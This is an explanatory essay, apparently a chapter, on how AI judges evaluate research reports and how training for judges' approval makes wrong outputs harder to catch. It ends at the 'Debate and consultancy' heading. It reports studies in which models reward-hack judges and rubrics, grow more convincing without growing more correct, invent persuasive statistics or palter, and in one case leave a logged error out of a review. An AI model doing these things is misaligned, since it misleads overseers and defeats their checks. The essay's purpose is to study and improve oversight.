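Researchers have mostly run the reverse experiment on AI judges. They damage a report's reasoning or facts while keeping it fluent and coherent, then see whether the score falls.

### From prompt to score

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu et al., 2025) describes a typical way of scoring AI-written research reports. The judge receives the report and a prompt explaining the criteria. It gives 0 to 4 points each for comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity, insightfulness and overall quality, and must justify each score in writing. In separate steps, it compares pairs of paragraphs to find repetition and checks claims against their cited sources, then averages the results. Other benchmarks combine their criteria into one weighted total.

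For the five quality scores, this is a *reference-free judge*: it has no correct answer to compare the report with. The third cargo-bike report would probably do well on all five, because it covers sales, growth and revenue, its parts agree, and its advice to open twelve shops might count as insight. The second report would lose points for coherence because it gives conflicting figures, even though one of them is right.

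Fan and colleagues had three experts score 120 reports, then adjusted the AI judge's prompts by hand until its scores came close to the experts'. The scores still differed by an average of 0.72 points on the quality criteria, more than the gap in overall quality between the best and worst of the four commercial systems they tested (3.54 and 2.93), though errors partly cancel out when averaged over 100 reports per system. A judge that agrees with experts about clarity and coherence may still miss a false sales figure.

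### Polished answers with wrong facts

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether good writing can outweigh wrong facts. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, some with factual errors and others with language mistakes, and edited the answers where needed. Crowd workers, experts and AI models then compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, in which a higher rating means an answer wins more often. The table shows the ratings for some of the answers that were about 100 words long.

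| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct facts, bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

GPT-4 rated answers with several major errors above correct answers with bad grammar. The 90-point gap means the wrong answer would win about 63% of the time. Based on the experts' ratings, it would win about 22% of the time, though those ratings are rough because the experts made only 200 comparisons. The crowd workers hardly distinguished between any of the answers.

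GPT-4 is an old model, but later work found similar problems. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges give more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following.

Some of these biases have since weakened or reversed. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the same pairs of answers to two judges from an earlier benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and to five models from 2026. Beyond the changes expected by chance, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts by the older judges, and at most 6 by any of the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five newer judges penalised it. But an emotional tone or an invented citation affected the newer judges as much as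 the older ones.

These were short answers, and in the tests of padding and tone both answers were correct, so the judges did not have to choose between style and truth. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that AI judges' scores for research proposals shifted when the proposals were rewritten to change only their style. People who checked 320 pairs of originals and rewrites thought that 93.1% of the rewrites had kept the scientific content.

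AI judges may also favour text that is predictable to them. *Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, based on the probability the model gives each successive word. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) compared ratings by AI models and people. The models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. This resembles the effect of processing fluency on people. It could favour AI-written reports, which are probably quite predictable to a similar model.

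Predictability explains only part of what judges prefer. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the difference in perplexity between two answers correlated with the judge's preference at about -0.3 to -0.4, which explains roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. That test compared answers in different languages, and the judge favoured English even when perplexity was equal.

### Separate scores for each criterion

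Wu and Aji proposed asking judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, which helped GPT-4 considerably. On accuracy alone, it rated answers with several major errors at 794 and correct answers with bad grammar at 1018. At those ratings, the wrong answer would win only about 22% of the time.

But correct answers in good English scored 1200 for accuracy. The ungrammatical ones contained no more factual errors, so language quality apparently affected the accuracy score, although some grammar mistakes may have made the facts unclear. Separate questions did not help the crowd workers, who rated short answers with several major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones.

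A *halo effect* occurs when a judge's impression of one quality affects the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in twelve AI judges of student essays by calculating how strongly scores for different criteria remained correlated after accounting for the quality of the essays. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. It is unclear whether people do better, because the figures for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one statistical calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

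*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the judge consider one criterion at a time in its main tests to avoid halo effects. Judging criteria separately does not reliably remove other biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. When they replaced one overall question with six questions about separate criteria and averaged the results, the average bias rose slightly or moderately in six models, stayed the same in one and fell in one.

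Separate scores are useful mainly because they stop good writing from offsetting poor accuracy in a single total, but they don't give the judge new information about whether the claims are true.

### Flawed reasoning in fluent reports

Lukassen and colleagues also tested whether judges notice bad reasoning, but their examples were absurd. One answer used unicorn horns and a dragon's scale to calculate the price of a pen. Such reasoning is incoherent as well as invalid, so a judge could reject it without following the argument.

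In *DREAM*, Elad Ben Avraham and colleagues at Amazon made the flaws much harder to see. They chose ten questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as how a 10% price cut would affect an online shop's sales next month. An AI research agent wrote two reports on each question from the same source material. One was sound, and the other was fluent and well structured but contained unsupported causal claims, circular reasoning, false equivalences or cherry-picked evidence.

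The researchers scored all 20 reports with DeepResearch Bench, an existing benchmark in which an AI judge writes criteria for each question and compares the report with a reference report. The flawed reports scored only about 9% lower on average than the sound ones, and several scored higher than their sound counterparts.

The researchers' own evaluator gave the flawed reports scores about 40% lower. Before it reads a report, it researches the question online and writes questions to test the reasoning, each with a plan for checking the answer. It then traces the report's argument, looks for outside evidence, and deducts points from a starting score of 10 for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence.

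Ben Avraham and colleagues tested their own method on only ten pairs of reports, and the flaws they planted resembled those their evaluator penalizes. The two percentages also come from different scales, and a large drop in scores for flawed reports doesn't show that the evaluator scores sound ones fairly. It is unclear how much the web search contributed. A judge can find a circular argument without searching, so the probing questions may explain much of the improvement. The finding that the existing benchmark sometimes scored the flawed version higher is more robust.

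### Reports with outdated facts

In a second experiment, the researchers used 20 questions about fast-changing subjects. The agent wrote three reports on each question. One used information up to December 2025, and the other two excluded sources published after the start of January 2025 and January 2024, respectively. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Score | Current | January 2025 | January 2024 |
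|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, DeepResearch Bench | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| Insight, DeepResearch Bench | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |
| Key-information coverage, DREAM | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |

Losing almost a year of news did not change the average comprehensiveness score. Scores rose for ten questions and fell for the other ten. Without the question on the US bitcoin reserve, where the score jumped from 48 to 79, the average would have fallen from 50.1 to 48.5. Losing that much news should lower the average more than that. On the question about the current pope, comprehensiveness rose from 48 to 54 with the January 2025 limit, although Pope Francis died that April. DREAM's score for the same question fell from 64 to 0.

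The criteria explain much of the difference. For a question about the deadline for TikTok's owner to sell its US business, one DeepResearch Bench criterion was whether the report gave the exact deadline. An outdated report can meet that criterion with a date that no longer applies. DREAM's checklist included whether the report gave the deadline as January 23, 2026.

DREAM's evaluator looked up that date before judging, which in effect gave it part of an answer key, so outdated reports were almost bound to score lower. This is a sensible way to catch old information, but it depends on the evaluator finding the right facts. An evaluator that read the same careless blog post as the cargo-bike system might put 160,000 on its checklist.

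### False claims with matching sources

Like DEER, DeepResearch Bench compares claims with the sources cited for them. Ben Avraham and colleagues used 15 pairs of claims to test how far this helps. Each pair had a true claim with a reliable source and a false claim with a source that supported it. One false claim was that about 46% of bitcoin transactions are illegal. Its source was a 2019 study, while the source for the true claim put the share below 1%.

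The researchers gradually replaced the true claims in a set of 15 with false ones. DeepResearch Bench's citation check scored the set at about 100% throughout, even when every claim was false, because it is designed to test whether claims match their sources, and all of them did. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion as the share of false claims rose.

This was an easy test for a program that searches the web, because many of the false claims were well-known myths with published corrections, including that the Earth is flat and that people use only 10% of their brains. But a wrong sales figure in a small market may have no published correction.

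When it scores a whole report, the evaluator picks the 30 most important claims and searches in neutral terms. For instance, it looks for the current inflation rate instead of for evidence that inflation has dropped to 2%. It collects passages for and against each claim, then calculates

(supported + 0.5 × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

The formula leaves out claims that the evaluator cannot verify. If the evaluator confirms 12 claims, finds 3 contradicted and cannot verify another 15, the report scores 80%, although only 12 of the 30 claims were confirmed. In a report with 300 claims, the evaluator would not check the other 270.

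Ben Avraham and colleagues compared three open-source research agents and found that the one with the best citation score (15.9 out of 100) had the lowest factuality score (44.6). The agent with the highest factuality score (58.2) scored only 4.8 for citations, mainly because it rarely cited specific sources. A comparison of three agents built on different models can't establish a general pattern, but it shows why a reader needs both scores.

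*CompareDR* (2026) prompts its judge to give separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true. The judge may use additional sources only for the second verdict, so a true claim still fails the citation check if the cited source doesn't support it.

### How often citations support the claim

Many citations in AI-written reports don't support the claims attached to them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with web search, then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. For the eleven leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the claims were supported. A reader who clicks a link will therefore usually find a page on the right subject, which may be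 reassuring even when the page doesn't support the claim.

More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were relevant. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when combining many sources.

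Other studies give different figures, partly because their questions and rules differ. Fan and colleagues found that the source fully supported the claim in 55% to 71% of claim-source pairs in reports from four commercial systems. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, cite a range of 40% to 80%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites 78% to 94% on DeepResearch Bench, but only 65% for the best system's citation quality on another benchmark, DRACO.

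Onweller and colleagues' strict rules may explain some of their low figures. They counted uncertain cases as unsupported and applied a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Newer models may also do better. But AI judges do most of this checking, and *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) points to research in which such judges accepted claims that the cited passage did not justify. The true support rates could therefore be lower than reported.

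### How many planted errors AI judges catch

AI reviewers of scientific papers miss most planted errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several AI reviewing systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, and three systems built on a much larger model did so in 15% to 21%. The best system missed some inconsistent numbers, so AI reviewers can overlook incoherence too. In some cases, that system had recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

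As in Litvak's test, omissions are especially hard to detect. When Fox and colleagues ran tests on clinical notes, the best set-ups caught only 25% to 37% of planted omissions. A judge can compare a sentence with a source, but to notice an omission it has to work out what should have been there.

Some systems have a second AI model review a report before anyone else sees it. Rasheed and colleagues warn that this reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, so it can confirm that the report is consistent but miss errors in the plan or sources. In one of their examples, an AI system was supposed to reduce the resources needed to train neural networks. Its method improved accuracy but used more resources, yet its paper still presented this as better efficiency.

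AI judges do much better on some tasks. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a majority vote of AI judges caught 87% of the faults that researchers planted in AI agents' work on clinical tasks. Adding a simple rule-based checker raised this to 97%. These judges saw the steps the agents took, not just a finished artifact. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults overall but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check.

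As with human reviewers, several AI judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each catch 70% of flaws. If their errors are independent, a majority vote catches 78%, but if they all miss the same flaws, the vote still catches only 70%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that judges sharing a prompt did not make independent errors, even when they came from different model families. If fluent writing leads one judge to miss a flaw, the others may well miss it too.

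## What training for a judge's approval does to errors

The errors that remain after preference training tend to be the ones the judge can't detect. When the judge catches an error, the model gets less reward and learns to avoid errors of that kind. But work with an error the judge misses gets as much reward as correct work, so training does not discourage that error.

### How approval selects errors

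Suppose a model writes 1,000 market reports, of which 600 are correct, 200 contradict themselves like the second cargo-bike report, and 200 are wrong but consistent like the third. A judge who only reads them accepts 95% of the correct reports, 10% of the contradictory ones and 90% of the wrong but consistent ones. For simplicity, suppose also that after each round of training, each kind makes up the same share of the model's new reports as it did of the reports the judge last accepted.

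| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 74% | 77% |
| Self-contradictory | 20% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Consistently wrong | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Share of all reports the judge accepts | 77% | 92% | 94% |
| Share of wrong reports the judge accepts | 50% | 82% | 89% |

The last row is the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right. Training has made more of the model's reports correct. But the judge, applying the same standards as before, now rejects only about one in nine of the wrong reports, down from half. If all the correct reports are coherent, the likelihood ratio of coherence has fallen from 2 to about 1.

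Accuracy rose in this example because the model could already write correct reports and only had to write them more often. A model that can't find the right sales figure may still learn to make its figures agree with each other. If it turned all 200 contradictory reports into consistent but wrong ones, the judge would accept 93% of its reports instead of 77%, but the number of correct reports wouldn't change. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning more reward without getting better at the intended task.

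### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary preference training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They call this effect *U-Sophistry*, where the U stands for "unintended" because the developers never ask the model to mislead anyone.

The study used two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, averaging roughly 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

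Wen and colleagues used automatic substitutes for the evaluators to assign rewards during training. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI answers. For the programming problems, they rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

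The table compares people's judgments of the models before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

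True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the change. Less effort doesn't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

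Coherence seems to have been part of the reason. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. Wen and colleagues found that after training, the arguments kept to one answer and contained subtler fallacies. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more persuasive. In one case, an evaluator cited its made-up statistics as a reason to agree.

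The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow a program had to rely on a few tests of their own, and the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of them. So training for approval favours whatever the judge will accept, whether or not it is readable. In one task that was a consistent argument, and in the other it was a program that passed a few simple tests.

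### Bugs in the experiment

These results are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they first appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found what they consider major bugs.

The most serious ones affected the question-answering task. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training was given only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can learn almost nothing except persuasion. In their reruns of the original set-up, the trained models gave the same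 letter, A or B depending on the model, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, which used the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. They found no support for the original claim in this setting.

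They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but the older model or the original prompts must also have contributed to the fall in accuracy. When they cut the passages again in another run and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Since the reward still went up, the model was evidently earning much of it for something other than correct answers.

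Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study either. Their corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. The same thing could have happened here as in the example of the 1,000 reports, where accuracy improved but the remaining errors became harder to catch.

They agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that it has happened in deployed systems that developers optimised for users' feedback. But they object that this experiment shows little about how strong the effect is in standard training, where paid annotators give the feedback.

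A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that real people with little time can't check long articles either. They also stress that they never explicitly rewarded deception. A commenter objects that the paper presented its set-up as natural and contrasted it with studies that use rewards "designed to be hacked". The objection is fair, because the paper never mentions that the passages were missing or cut.

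The reply is still somewhat persuasive in the retailer's case, because a judge without the trade association's statistics is like a reward model without the passage. On this reading, the question-answering results show what can happen when the judge can't check the answer and the model usually can't find it.

The programming result has held up better. Training cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the effect.

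*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and misleading language. More than 80% of the trained model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace test set, the model more often used empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements). These measures of the model's language don't show how many errors evaluators missed.

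### The judge-truth gap

A cleaner test needs a task with indisputable answers that the judge could in principle work out. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with whole-number answers. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training problem and then judged them without an answer key. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, then repeated the process once. A separate program checked the answers against the real solutions, but its results were not used in training or judging.

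Over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted (the pass rate) rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on average. Accuracy was 0.21 before training and 0.20 after it. Zhou calls the difference between the two the *judge-truth gap*:

gap = pass rate − accuracy

The gap depends on two kinds of mistake. Let *a* be the accuracy, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts the right answers it doesn't wrongly reject, plus the wrong answers that fool it:

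pass rate = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting *a* from both sides gives

gap = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

Before training, *a* was 0.209, *f* was 0.651 and *m* was about 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. In one run, training raised *f* to 0.906 and left the other two almost unchanged, so the gap grew to about 0.72. The gap after training averaged 0.74 over all three runs. Nearly all of the growth came from the judge becoming more likely to accept wrong answers.

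To find out whether the answers or the judge had changed, Zhou also had the original, untrained judge score the new answers. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a smaller sample, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and no more elaborate. They were cleanly laid out but contained faulty arithmetic.

A control experiment used the same training method and problems but rewarded answers for matching the real solution instead of winning the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. In the comparable run that rewarded approval, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflated pass rate therefore came from rewarding approval, not from the training method. But the control needs an answer key, and developers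 use judges mainly when they don't have one.

### How large the gap can get

The gap can be at most 1 − *a*, because the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and the false-negative rate can't be below 0. If a model is right 90% of the time, for example, the gap can't exceed 10 points even if the judge accepts everything. Zhou calculates this limit from accuracy before training, and the table shows how close Zhou's models came to it.

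| Setting | Accuracy before training | Upper bound | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4B model, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4B model, factual questions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

Zhou describes the bound as falsifiable, but much of it follows from arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. The informative results are that accuracy stayed about the same during training and that the gap came close to the bound when accuracy was low. On the factual questions the gap was slightly negative, which means the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

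Zhou artificially lowered the accuracy in the first two rows by suppressing the models' step-by-step reasoning, so that they would often fail on an easy task. When the models could reason, there was little gap. All the models had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems are thought to have, and the main test used short maths answers.

But the gap can be small even when the judge misses most of the errors. In the third row, which comes from a single run, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The gap was only 9 points because there were few wrong answers to accept.

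Training for approval also doesn't seem to produce this kind of reward hacking every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, the judge's pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

Selection can produce a gap without any training. In another test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, this time with its normal reasoning, and then judged them. The gap was 20 points with one program per problem and 59 points when the judge chose from all 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A retailer who ordered 16 cargo-bike reports and kept the one an AI judge rated highest would be selecting in the same way.

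### Why panels of judges fail too

A panel of judges from different companies can still accept most wrong answers, even when every judge must approve an answer. Zhou tested a panel made up of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model, which come from Alibaba, Meta and Google. After training, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across three runs, and 55% in the best run.

Part of the explanation is that each judge was easy to fool on its own. The three accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. Even if their mistakes had been independent, all three would have agreed to accept

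0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47%

The judges' mistakes also overlapped, which added the other 8 points. All three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected from independent judges. The overlap mattered more before training, when the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have accepted 24%.

According to Zhou, the overlap occurs because all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose that half of the wrong answers look plausible, and that each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If the judges' errors were independent, a panel of three that had to agree would accept only 12.5%. But the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, so the panel accepts 90% × 90% × 90%, or 73%, of the plausible half and almost none of the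 rest, which is about 36% in total. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the panel accepts 73% of all wrong answers. Changing the voting rule doesn't help, because every judge is more likely to accept a plausible answer than an implausible one.

Training with the panel's approval as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in the training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. A single judge told to solve the problem itself and reject when unsure still accepted 72% of wrong answers. *Commit-first judging*, in which the judge must settle on its own answer before using the one under review, worked far better.

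Other researchers have found overlapping mistakes among judges even when nobody had trained a model against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, *ρ*, into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

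effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

With *k* = 9 judges and *ρ* = 0.391, the result is 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the items have no clear answer, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so a few of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements.

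More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were right about 92% of the time on one benchmark. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than one judge. Adding weaker models made the panel's errors more independent but lowered its accuracy to 91.5%. Agreement among good judges is still evidence, since they are usually right, but a second and third opinion add much less than they seem to.

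### Training on lists of criteria

Medical advice and scientific explanations resemble a long report more than school maths does. Developers increasingly train models on such tasks by having an AI judge check each answer against a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and rewarding the model according to the share of criteria the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge used in training with three stronger models that checked the same criteria.

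With a weak training judge, many of the apparent improvements were false. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or touched on the right topic. With a stronger training judge, the share was between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

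A stronger judge solved only part of the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three reference models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were longer and contained more false claims. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding faults or on verified correctness.

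All the evaluators in that study were AI models, and they may have disliked the longer answers partly for their style. But *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split over the course of training. On medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Excessive strictness could explain why the stronger judge's scores were lower, but not why they fell while the training judge's rose.

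Yang and colleagues point to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which a model can meet on every question by opening with a bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. They left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so that no single trick would always work. The decline in science was smaller but still between 16 and 18 points.

Features that often accompany good work may be the first ones a model learns to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge known biases by adding a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups. This took about 120 steps or fewer in the three where the feature correlated most strongly with success early in training, and 300 to 480 steps in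 the other three. Six cases are few, and the study did not test coherence. But coherent answers are probably more often correct at the start of training, so the result suggests that a model would learn early to produce them.

### From short answers to long reports

None of these experiments trained a model on judges' approval of 30-page reports and then checked the reports' claims, and none varied coherence separately from the other things that make an answer convincing. The most direct evidence about coherence is Wen and colleagues' observation that arguments for wrong answers stopped contradicting themselves, but it comes from the task with the most serious bugs.

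The selection mechanism doesn't depend on length. It needs a judge that misses some errors and a model that can produce them, and both human and AI reviewers miss many errors in long documents. Longer documents could also weaken the training signal for correctness, because one overall score gives little information about which of 300 claims was wrong. But developers can add source checks to the reward, and a model that can search the web may find it easier to get a figure right than to make a wrong one convincing. That would resemble the corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues, in which a model that could read the whole passage learned to answer correctly.

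The possible size of the judge-truth gap also depends on what the judge is approving. If 99% of a report's claims are right, a judge who rules on each claim separately can overstate accuracy by at most one percentage point. But if errors are independent, only 5% of reports with 300 such claims are entirely correct, so a judge who certifies whole reports as error-free can overstate accuracy by up to 95 points. This stricter standard is excessive if the error is a misspelt street name, but not if it is in the sales figure behind a plan to open twelve shops.

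## Oversight schemes in which a judge reads the finished work

When judges miss errors in a finished document, an overseer can give them more to read alongside it. An AI critic can list the document's faults, a second AI can argue against it, or someone can break the assessment into smaller questions. The judge still decides by reading, and AI models have written most of what the judge reads.

### Direct rating

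Without such help, the judge reads the work and says whether it is right or how good it is. Preference training and most benchmarks with AI judges work this way. Nothing in the scheme requires the judge to look beyond a coherent text, so the third cargo-bike report would probably pass.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, mention several ways to improve the judging: choosing and training judges more carefully, holding structured discussions among experts, and requiring the AI to point out its important decisions. The last could help the retailer, who may be more likely to check the sales figure if the AI discloses that it came from a trade blog than if the figure simply appears in smooth prose. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such measures are enough for the hardest tasks.

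Research on people working with AI gives some reason to share that doubt. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination typically beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. But the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no average loss, so the loss may not apply to newer systems.

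### AI-written critiques

An AI-written critique can help a judge find errors in a smooth text by pointing to alleged faults. Checking one alleged fault is easier than searching 30 pages for one. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, experiments in 2022 and 2024 found that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in AI-written code. Safety assessments have also begun to include them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, includes a review of that assessment written by the company's own model, Claude.

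Critics also invent problems, and an invented fault can sound as convincing as a real one. Suppose 30% of a system's reports are flawed, and a critic alleges a serious fault in 80% of the flawed reports and 30% of the correct ones. Then 53% of the criticised reports are flawed, compared with 11% of the others, so the allegations are informative even to a judge who doesn't check them. But if the critic is good at spotting contradictions and poor at spotting consistent falsehoods, the 80% rate will fall as reports become more coherent. If it fell to 30%, the critic would allege faults in correct and flawed reports equally often, and its allegations would carry no information.

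The critic therefore needs some advantage over the judge. If it has only the report, it can point out the conflicting figures in the second cargo-bike report, but in the third it can only ask where the sales figure came from. A more capable critic may not solve the problem, because in the 2022 experiments, larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

### Smaller questions

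Decomposition replaces a question the judge can't answer with several the judge can, then combines the answers. Many proposals for scalable oversight build on this idea. The judge reads one part at a time, like the mock jurors who judged piece by piece, and so is less likely to accept a weak part because the overall story is good.

For the third cargo-bike report, the questions might be:

- Do the association's statistics put annual sales at 160,000?
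- Does the growth rate follow from the sales figures?
- Does the revenue forecast follow from the growth rate?
- Does the forecast justify twelve new shops?

A judge with only the report will probably answer yes to the last three questions. The first question exposes the error only if somebody thinks to ask it and the judge can look up the answer. An AI that draws up questions by following the report's own argument may leave it out. Counting the yes answers would also be misleading, because three out of four looks like a good result even though failing the first question makes the other three irrelevant.

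Bowkis and colleagues raise two similar problems with breaking down research on whether an AI system is safe. Some of the smaller questions still require difficult judgments, such as how much we can learn about a more capable model from an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed one. The answers are also probabilities that depend on each other, and existing schemes have no good way to combine them. Decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far that is true of safety research.

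### Debate and consultancy

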